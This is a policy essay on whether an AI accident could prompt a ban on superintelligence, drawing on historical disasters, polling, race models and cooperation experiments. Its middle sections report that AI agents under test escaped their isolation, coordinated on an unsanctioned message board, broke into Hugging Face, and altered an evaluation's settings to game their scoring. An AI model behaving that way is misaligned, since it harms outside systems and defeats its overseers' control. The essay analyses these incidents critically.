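Other countries had already given up on large airships. Britain did so after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The American navy lost the Akron and 73 men in 1933, and a second large airship two years later. Meanwhile, aeroplanes were improving quickly. In the summer of 1939, Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in about a day. A ticket cost slightly less than one on the Hindenburg, which had taken two or three days.

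The fire ended the last serious airship passenger service, and with aeroplanes available, nobody had a good reason to start another. Without the fire, airships might have kept going for a few more years, until the war or the new airliners stopped them. No government needed to outlaw airships, and a few still fly.

### Thalidomide

Drug regulation is arguably a better example of a lasting response to disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 children before birth, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. The maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. Few American children were affected, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve it without more evidence.

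Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over high prices, but his bill had stalled. In July 1962 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a version of the bill. Until then, a new drug could go on sale unless the agency objected in time. The new law made companies wait for approval and prove that their drugs worked.

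Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The problem was safety, and a 1938 law already required companies to show that their drugs were safe. Congress had passed that law after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Kefauver's proposal only loosely matched the thalidomide disaster, but it was already drafted. Supporters of an AI ban could find this encouraging, since a bill may pass for a different reason than the one it was written for.

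The 1962 law has lasted more than sixty years, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, as most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted for smarter-than-human AI. But it is a licensing system, and companies have brought thousands of new drugs to market under it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide itself, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy.

### The Castle Bravo test

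The nearest precedent for rival states restraining a dangerous technology after an accident began on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks of the explosion.

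The Partial Test Ban Treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in 1958, but the pause collapsed in 1961. They signed the treaty in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders on both sides. Castle Bravo achieved little by Birkland's two-year standard, but it prompted a proposal, and continuing worry about fallout kept that proposal under discussion until political conditions allowed a treaty.

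The treaty forbade tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, largely because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to detect underground tests. The United States conducted most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. France and China did not sign, and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The signatories therefore curbed the fallout that had alarmed people but continued to develop the weapons. An AI treaty with the same flaw might stop companies from releasing dangerous models but not from training them in private.

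### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 killed about 15 million people in its first two years. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over weeks, and it struck everywhere. It still dominated the agenda, and governments agreed they needed better defences.

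In May 2025 the World Health Organization's member states approved a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO (2025), the regional health agency for the Americas. The United States refused to take part. UN Geneva (2025) reported that the agreement would need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

Countries cannot sign the WHO pandemic agreement until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, and the vaccines and treatments that come from studying them. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported that they wanted another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators will hold three more sessions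 between January and March 2027, aiming to finish by May.

A dispute about sharing vaccines has held up the pandemic agreement for a year and a half, and doubts about the danger have played little part. African countries and their allies insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must carry equal weight, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Under the African group's proposal, samples and data would stay in the countries or regions they came from, and manufacturers would have to sign contracts to use them. An AI ban would raise harder questions of the same kind, such as who may keep the strongest existing models. It would also require governments to give up a technology, which is more than the preparation and cooperation the pandemic agreement asks for.

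### Harms that led to no ban

Cappelen and colleagues concede that large harms often lead to no ban. Cars kill over a million people a year, yet they keep getting bigger. Cappelen and colleagues put deaths from air pollution at about 7 million a year. A newer estimate is 7.9 million for 2023, or about 13% of all deaths, according to allAfrica's *Failure of COP31 to Reach Agreement Threatens Global Health*. COP31, the November 2026 climate conference, ended without an agreement, partly because governments disagreed about moving away from fossil fuels.

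These deaths happen one at a time, all over the world, and when air pollution is the cause, no death certificate lists the car or power station responsible. They also come from things people use every day.

London's experience suggests that the timing of deaths matters as well as the number. Coal smoke had been shortening Londoners' lives for centuries. In December 1952, still weather trapped it over the city for five days, and officials soon attributed about 4,000 deaths to the smog. Later estimates run as high as 12,000. The government was reluctant to act until an MP, Gerald Nabarro, introduced his own bill, which he withdrew when the government promised legislation. The Clean Air Act of 1956 restricted smoke, but households could still heat their homes by switching to smokeless fuels.

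### What the strong responses had in common

The cases suggest that advocates should have a proposal ready before the disaster. Kefauver had a bill, Germany had its old phase-out law, and Congress had been debating oil spills for years. It also helps if few parties have to agree. Thalidomide and the London smog each needed only one legislature to act, and the test ban needed three governments, whereas the pandemic negotiators have to satisfy almost every country.

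Above all, people could keep most of what they wanted. Patients had other drugs, Londoners had other fuels, and the nuclear powers could test underground. Germany gave up more, but it could get electricity from coal, gas, wind and its neighbours. Cappelen and colleagues say that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the technology. Past accidents support this, but the condition is rarely met, because governments nearly always found an adjustment and preferred it to giving up the technology.

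Even these lessons come from a biased sample. People remember the Hindenburg partly because airships disappeared afterwards. To measure what accidents do, one would have to list serious accidents without regard to their consequences and then count the bans. Such a list would include the collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975, which killed at least 26,000 people. The Chinese government kept the details quiet for decades, and it went on to build the largest hydroelectric dam in the world. It would also include the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people and left the world's pesticide industry in business. (There may be some bias in the other direction too, since few people would remember a technology that an accident had killed in its infancy.)

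Famous accidents are also easily blamed for declines that had already begun. By 1937, when the Hindenburg burned, hardly anyone outside Germany still wanted large passenger airships, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954 and killed 56 people, 20 more than the Hindenburg fire. But airlines badly wanted jets. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, engineers redesigned the aircraft, and by October 1958 jets were carrying passengers across the Atlantic. Demand for AI in 2026 is much more like demand for jets, since AI developers are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars to build more of it.

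## Whether an AI accident would lead to a ban

Airlines kept buying jets after the Comet crashes because passengers wanted to fly in them and engineers could find the fault. To lead to a ban, an AI accident would have to be harder to move on from. Cappelen and colleagues say that the accident has to be large, that an AI system has to have clearly caused it, and that there must have been no easy way to avoid it by adjusting the system.

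"A Cultural Plateau" argues that if an AI wiped out half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree never to use such systems again, but that expecting a tiny accident to stop AI research puts too much trust in people.

The condition about cause is hard to meet because almost any AI accident will also involve a human mistake. Somebody will have given the AI a careless instruction, connected it to a system it should not have had access to, or missed an alarm. People who want AI development to continue can then blame that person, and they will often be partly right.

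An AI accident may not lead to a ban even if everyone blames the AI, because people will be tempted to think that its developers can fix the problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can do this as other engineers can. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven missions that NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, many AI accidents will have no easy fix. But a ban depends on what people believe, and they may see no need for one if the model stops misbehaving in public and so appears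 to be fixed.

### Size against likelihood

Larger accidents are more likely to persuade people to ban powerful AI but less likely to happen, so the accident that leads to a ban may be neither the most common kind nor the worst. An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine.

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then causes a ban | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
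| Small | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Large | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |

The contributions add up to 8.8 percentage points. This slightly overstates the chance of a ban, because it double-counts the futures in which two accidents would each have been enough to cause one. If the accidents are independent, the chance that none of them causes a ban is 0.982 × 0.955 × 0.975, or 91.4%, which leaves an 8.6% chance of a ban.

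Medium accidents account for about half of the total, so the total depends heavily on how likely such an accident is to cause a ban, which nobody knows. Lowering that probability to 5% would reduce the total to 5.7%, and raising it to 30% would increase the total to 12.9%.

Real accidents would not be independent either. Several small ones might make people more willing to act after a medium-sized one. Or people might get used to them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that by the time an attempt works, it will be too late.

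The 8.6% is also only the chance of getting a ban. A frightened legislature could pass one that its successors repealed ten years later.

### A longer checklist

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI have drawn up a longer list of conditions for a useful warning shot. The event has to be likely and come early enough for a response to help. It has to be visceral, and it has to be sudden, because people adjust to harm that builds up slowly. It has to be surprising, because people don't change their minds over something they fully expected. They have to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and it has to turn them against further development. Finally, well-placed people have to be ready to argue for a response that has already been worked out.

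The researchers tried this list on three kinds of accident that people often discuss, and none of them did well.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but the public might never learn that AI had played a part. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and showing that a chatbot had helped make a virus would be even harder. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to deal with AI while companies carried on developing it. Scientists would be using AI to look for treatments, which would make campaigning against it awkward.

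Military uses of AI are often secret, and armies have adopted them gradually. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which speeds up the choice of targets. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would shock people, but they might blame the police force or the robots' manufacturer rather than the companies developing the robots' AI. Generals who see AI winning battles will want more of it, as will a public that would rather lose machines than soldiers.

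Cyberattacks on infrastructure are likely, and people would notice losing their water or fuel. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, an attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. But cyberattacks are now so familiar that another would surprise few people, and the usual response is to buy better defences, which increasingly use AI. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model to automate most of a hacking campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence.

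The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. In all three cases, backlash is the weak point, because AI is useful against the harm it helped to cause. But in all three, the AI does more or less what somebody wants. An AI that acted against its developers' wishes might cause more of a backlash, since more AI is a less obvious remedy for AI that nobody can control. There was a small example in the summer of 2026.

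### The break-ins of summer 2026

Over several days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told the agents to. Two staff members of the AI safety organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the break-in. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

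About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF). According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI also said that five agents got into its own research computers on 19 July and changed an evaluation's settings.

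In the second week of September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Somebody had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, but Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' reckless reasoning. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

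These break-ins were small accidents that injured nobody, as far as anyone has reported, but people once expected accidents of this kind to be decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people argued that the world would surely take notice if anyone ever caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen AIs do both in laboratory tests, and the world had mostly ignored it. Those tests were contrived, and perhaps the AIs were only playing a role. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to dismiss because the target was a real company.

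### Jacob Coxon's resignation

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Within two months, legislators had proposed the American and British bans on superintelligence. On 8 September, the day Sobel introduced the British ban, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and left two months before he was due to receive his shares. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added, as quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some who chose their words carefully in public expressed fear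 in private.

Other researchers had already left over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril". Coxon's post seems to have had a larger effect. It went viral within hours, and researchers still at the companies publicly backed him. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

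One difference may be that by September Coxon could point to actual incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that such incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. This is some evidence that an accident could lead to a ban, and it comes from a person who had recently worked at two of those companies. But Coxon did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race. He thought preventing one might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

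Coxon's critics included Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked. Delangue wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change", though he later offered to help with the measures that Amodei proposed that month. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected Coxon's comments as untrue, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. If the victim of a warning shot can doubt that it is strong evidence about the risk of extinction, people who only read about it can easily doubt it too.

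### What governments did

Governments responded mainly with statements, new bodies and, in one case, a lawsuit. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. Irtafax reported that she promised talks with the leading laboratories and work with other countries on evaluation and early warning. Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, and five days later he said he would create his AI force.

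California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Two weeks later, Burnham gave his warning about a tipping point.

By early December, no legislature had passed a ban or even a pause. Business Today reported that OpenAI had paused parts of the development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. But by September, the model led Epoch AI's index.

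### Polls before and after

The closest comparison of polling from before and after the break-ins suggests that they did little to change public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March 2026 and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. However, the question only covers daily life, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse.

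Concern had also been fairly flat for years before the summer. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, just before the attack, compared with 50% a year earlier and 52% in the summer of 2023. The big rise, from 38% to 52%, had come in the first half of 2023. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, which brought it back to about its 2023 level of 40%.

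In May, 71% of Americans thought that AI development was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). In October, an AP-NORC poll put the figure at 64%, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). The difference is not reliable evidence that worry fell during months when it should have risen, because two pollsters can easily get different answers in the same week.

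Worry about extinction in particular has grown since 2023, but almost entirely among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The increase could have happened at any time in those three years, so the break-ins may have caused little of it. If the break-ins raised concern among conservatives at all, they only offset an earlier decline.

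Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, ran into the same divide. In its first round of tests, it told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then revised its script after the full extent of the Hugging Face attack came out. Citing an event makes sense when the audience distrusts the people giving the warnings. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

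Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is encouraging for regulation but matters less for a plateau, which would be hard to justify to anyone without that worry.

People may also draw a different lesson from the news than supporters of a ban hope. After a summer of reports about rogue agents, Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Someone who mainly fears misuse has reason to want controls on who may use AI and for what, but less reason to want development stopped.

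### Which conditions the break-ins met

The attack on Hugging Face met the condition about cause unusually well, because the agents acted without instructions and outside investigators examined their reasoning. A cyberattack on water utilities in Minnesota the same month disrupted a service that people depend on, but it was unclear at first whether the attackers had used AI.

The break-ins were clearly too small, and they were not visceral, because there was nothing to film and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. They did not seem very sudden to the public either, because the details came out over several weeks. They were timely, because development could still be stopped. A response was only partly ready, because Scher and colleagues had published their draft treaty but legislators had not yet announced the two bills.

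People dispute whether OpenAI could easily have avoided the attack. California argues that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which implies that adequate ones would have prevented the attack. If the state wins, other developers can say that they take more care. Anthropic attributes its own incidents to reckless reasoning, which is more troubling because a company can't fix it simply by disconnecting hardware.

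METR wants companies to record incidents like these and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. Their answers could considerably affect the chance of a ban. If they found an error in one company's training, the company would correct it and carry on. But they might find that agents learn to behave this way whenever developers reward them for high scores. The whole industry would then have a problem, and nobody could call it fixable without a working fix.

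So far the response has fallen well short of what a plateau would require. The companies proposed to slow down, and most governments that acted chose supervision. By Birkland's rule of thumb, though, the effects of the attack could still appear as late as the summer of 2028. The absence of a ban is also weak evidence about the numbers in the table above, because we should expect no ban after one small accident whether the chance of a ban was 2% or 20%.

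### The Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that if accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban, people who prevent accidents may be making a ban less likely. They illustrate this with what they call the Crucial Scenario.

In one hypothetical scenario, developers build an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts AI, and developers go on to build a much more powerful system that can get past the safety technology of 2030. They release it in 2040, and it destroys humanity. If the safety technology had failed in 2030, the city would have been lost, but the world might have banned further development in time.

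Cappelen and colleagues say that much safety research therefore has a hidden opportunity cost. With the table's invented numbers, the chance of a ban would fall from 8.6% to 6.9% if safety researchers prevented every small accident, and to 4.3% if they prevented every medium accident but no others. Preventing everyday mishaps would thus reduce the chance of a ban much less than preventing near-disasters like the one in the scenario.

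The three philosophers recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. They accept that preventing a given accident spares people the harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

Regulators could require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it (licensing), or let the company release it but make it pay for any damage (liability). Cappelen and colleagues think that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent accidents. It is not obvious that it is less likely to, since a liability rule that worked well would also prevent accidents by giving companies a financial reason to avoid causing damage.

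The other lesson is that supporters of a ban should blame the whole industry for an accident rather than a few bad actors. California's lawsuit does the opposite by holding one company responsible for its own safeguards. Supporters would do better to present the attack on Hugging Face alongside Anthropic's four incidents and METR's dozens of others, and ask why so many developers have the same problem.

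### Objections to leveraging accidents

An obvious objection to letting an accident happen is that it would kill people who have not agreed to die for the sake of AI policy. In the Crucial Scenario, the victims are the inhabitants of a city. Somebody might reply that the accident would save more people in expectation than it killed. Suppose that a preventable accident would kill 10,000 people and raise the chance of a ban by 15 percentage points, and that a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 10 points. Letting the accident happen would then lower the chance of extinction by 1.5 points, which in expectation saves 120 million of the 8 billion people now alive.

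The sum is correct but a poor basis for deciding what to do. The 10,000 deaths are nearly certain, while the other two numbers are guesses. A person who already wants a ban is likely to guess high. The same sum would also justify causing the accident deliberately. Most people also think it is wrong to let someone die, when you could easily save them, in order to use their death as an argument.

The scenario is also flawed because it assumes that nobody reacts when a safety technology stops an AI that came close to destroying a city. Cappelen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a near-accident might be enough to produce a ban if it convinced people that the danger had been real. The attack on Hugging Face modestly supports this, since it influenced politics without killing anyone. So the best response is probably to stop the AI and then tell everyone how close it came. The main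 difficulty would be getting the news out, because the company that built the AI might prefer to keep quiet. Rules that require companies to report near-accidents would therefore help, and they would also make people safer in the meantime.

Leveraging by disclosure also leaves safety technology in place. The technology that saves the city in 2030 is part of oversight, another of the four layers of safety. Weakening oversight to improve the chance of a ban would be a mistake unless a ban was much more promising than oversight.

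Another objection is that an accident might make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, but they advise against waiting for a disaster to bring one about. A superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not give a warning first, so any warning shot will come from a much weaker AI, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must quickly build AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that the AI had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one.

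Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a wasted warning is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts had worried for years before Covid-19 that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. In August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted around the world, and the issue had become more partisan. It remains unclear whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the possibility alone might seem reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few researchers do this work, and Yudkowsky and Soares think society has gained almost nothing from it. The failure to restrict it is a discouraging precedent for AI, which has far more users and far richer defenders.

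They also give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrew its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were prepared to push for one. But many Americans turned against the Iraq war once they learned that Iraq did not have the weapons their government had cited to justify it. A ban justified by a misleading account of an accident could lose support in the same way, and it would need to keep its support for much longer than a war does.

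That problem would be far worse if somebody staged the accident. Cappelen and colleagues mention fake accidents as one way a ban might come about, with people who want a ban making it look as if an AI had caused a disaster. This would be dishonest, and it would probably fail. Investigators would go through the AI's records, as METR did at OpenAI, and the company that was blamed would have a strong motive to prove its innocence. The conspirators would have to keep the secret for as long as the ban was supposed to last. If it came out, people would have good reason to doubt the next warning, even if it were true.

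## The race between states

An accident that turned Americans against powerful AI would not stop a Chinese company from building it, and if that AI went wrong, Americans would die along with everyone else. A ban therefore protects a country only if rival states stop too, and each state has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to build powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one builds alone, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both states *L*. Otherwise, the builder gains *g* in wealth and power, and the state that held back loses *d* to it. If both build, they run the same risk, but neither gets ahead, so their gains cancel. The table gives a state's average score in each case, with numbers for *g* = 10, *d* = 10 and *L* = 100.

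| What happens | Average score | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state builds alone | (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* | 4.5 | −12 |
| The state holds back alone | −(1 − *p*)*d* − *pL* | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both build | −*pL* | −5 | −20 |

A state that expects its rival to build faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does. Holding back would only add the loss *d*, so building is its best reply unless catastrophe is certain. A state that expects its rival to hold back can prevent the catastrophe by holding back too. That is its best reply if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). With these numbers, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

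Below 9%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. At 5%, each state scores −5 when it could have scored 0. Promises don't help, because a state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure its rival would keep its own. A treaty would need penalties large enough to make building score worse than not building.

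When the chance of catastrophe is above 9%, each state would like to hold back if the other does, but neither wants to be the only one, so the decision depends on trust. A state should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do so is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*/*pL*. The more dangerous AI is, the less trust this requires. With these numbers, a state needs 90% confidence if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, 40% if it is 20%, and 10% if it is 50%.

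But each state acts on its own estimate of *p*, and one optimistic state is enough to spoil the outcome. If Beijing puts the risk at 30% and Washington at 3%, Washington will build whatever Beijing does. Beijing can see this, so it will build too, despite its fears. The researchers' median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 5%, is below the line, while their mean, 16%, is above it.

The level of risk at which both states would hold back depends on the stakes. A 5% risk would be enough if the loss were more than 19 times as large as the gain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In the game, that standard would make sense for a state that thought the loss was over 300,000 times as large as the gain. But they expect officials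 in an AI race to tolerate a risk of 10% or more if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

The game is arguably too pessimistic in assuming that a second builder adds no risk. If each project carried its own independent risk, joining the race would add *p*(1 − *p*)*L* to a state's expected losses and subtract (1 − *p*)*d*. The state would then gain by joining only if *p* were below *d*/*L*, which is 10% here. Above that, it should hold back even if its rival doesn't. The real risk is probably between these two cases, since projects that used the same training methods would share many flaws but could also make their own mistakes.

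### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be in a race to build AI, without giving them the option of stopping. Each team gets a random level of skill and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also feel some degree of enmity toward each other, and at the maximum, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

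Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if the range of skill is twice the advantage a team can get by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, maximum enmity | Five teams, maximum enmity | Two teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More rivals and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that more information does too. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has less reason to think that doing so would change the result. But adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is less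 likely to beat many others.

The finding about the number of teams is mildly encouraging for a ban, since the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. The finding about information looks worse, because a ban needs inspectors, who would learn how far each side had got. But these teams cannot agree to stop, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take.

Information helps once the racers can slow down and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what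 each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a company that gets far ahead has its own reason to stop, so its rival can pause without losing too much. Keeping pace with safety research is harder to sustain if companies can hide their capabilities for a while before releasing them, since a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that companies would find restraint easier if they cared about everyone else's losses. The difficulty for a plateau is that safety always advances in this model, so every pause ends. The companies hold back because they expect to be able to move on later, and a permanent ban would remove that reason.

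The level of risk at which restraint becomes possible varies a lot between models. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always play safe can be in equilibrium only if the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, compared with 9% in the model above. The threshold is higher because a player in that game loses only the winnings in a disaster, while playing unsafely against a safe opponent roughly doubles them. A leader who saw an AI catastrophe as losing a bet rather than losing the country would need similarly strong evidence of danger before holding back.

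### Experiments on averting a shared loss

Psychologists and economists have tested how well people cooperate against a common danger, mostly with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance.

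Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. The low-risk groups' choices were reasonable. A player who paid an equal share of €20 kept the other €20, while one who paid nothing in a group that failed kept €36 on average at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Failure was clearly worse for everyone only at the 90% risk, yet half of the groups facing that risk failed.

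These players knew how much was enough. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that groups could cooperate when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but not when they were unsure what threshold would trigger it. Their later experiment, which Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to ruin cooperation. Each of ten players could contribute up to 20 poker chips, half costing €0.10 each and half €1. Everyone received €0.05 for each chip anyone contributed, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15.

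| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

The value of one more chip explains most of this. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have contributed 149, one more chip saves a player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of loss by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth about €0.20, far less than the €1 that an expensive chip costs. It is worth about €0.80 when the range is 140 to 160 and about €1.55 when the range is 145 to 155. So when the threshold is uncertain, an expensive chip is worth its cost only in the narrowest range, which is also the only one in which any group succeeded.

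Hurlstone and his co-authors then tested whether a warning halfway through could rescue a group. Their 240 participants played a ten-round game like Milinski's, with a loss of 90% of their remaining money if they failed. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Judged against a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew it would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 raised this only to 40%. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70%, though with ten groups in each condition the improvement could have been chance. (Contributions after the narrow warning did clearly rise.)

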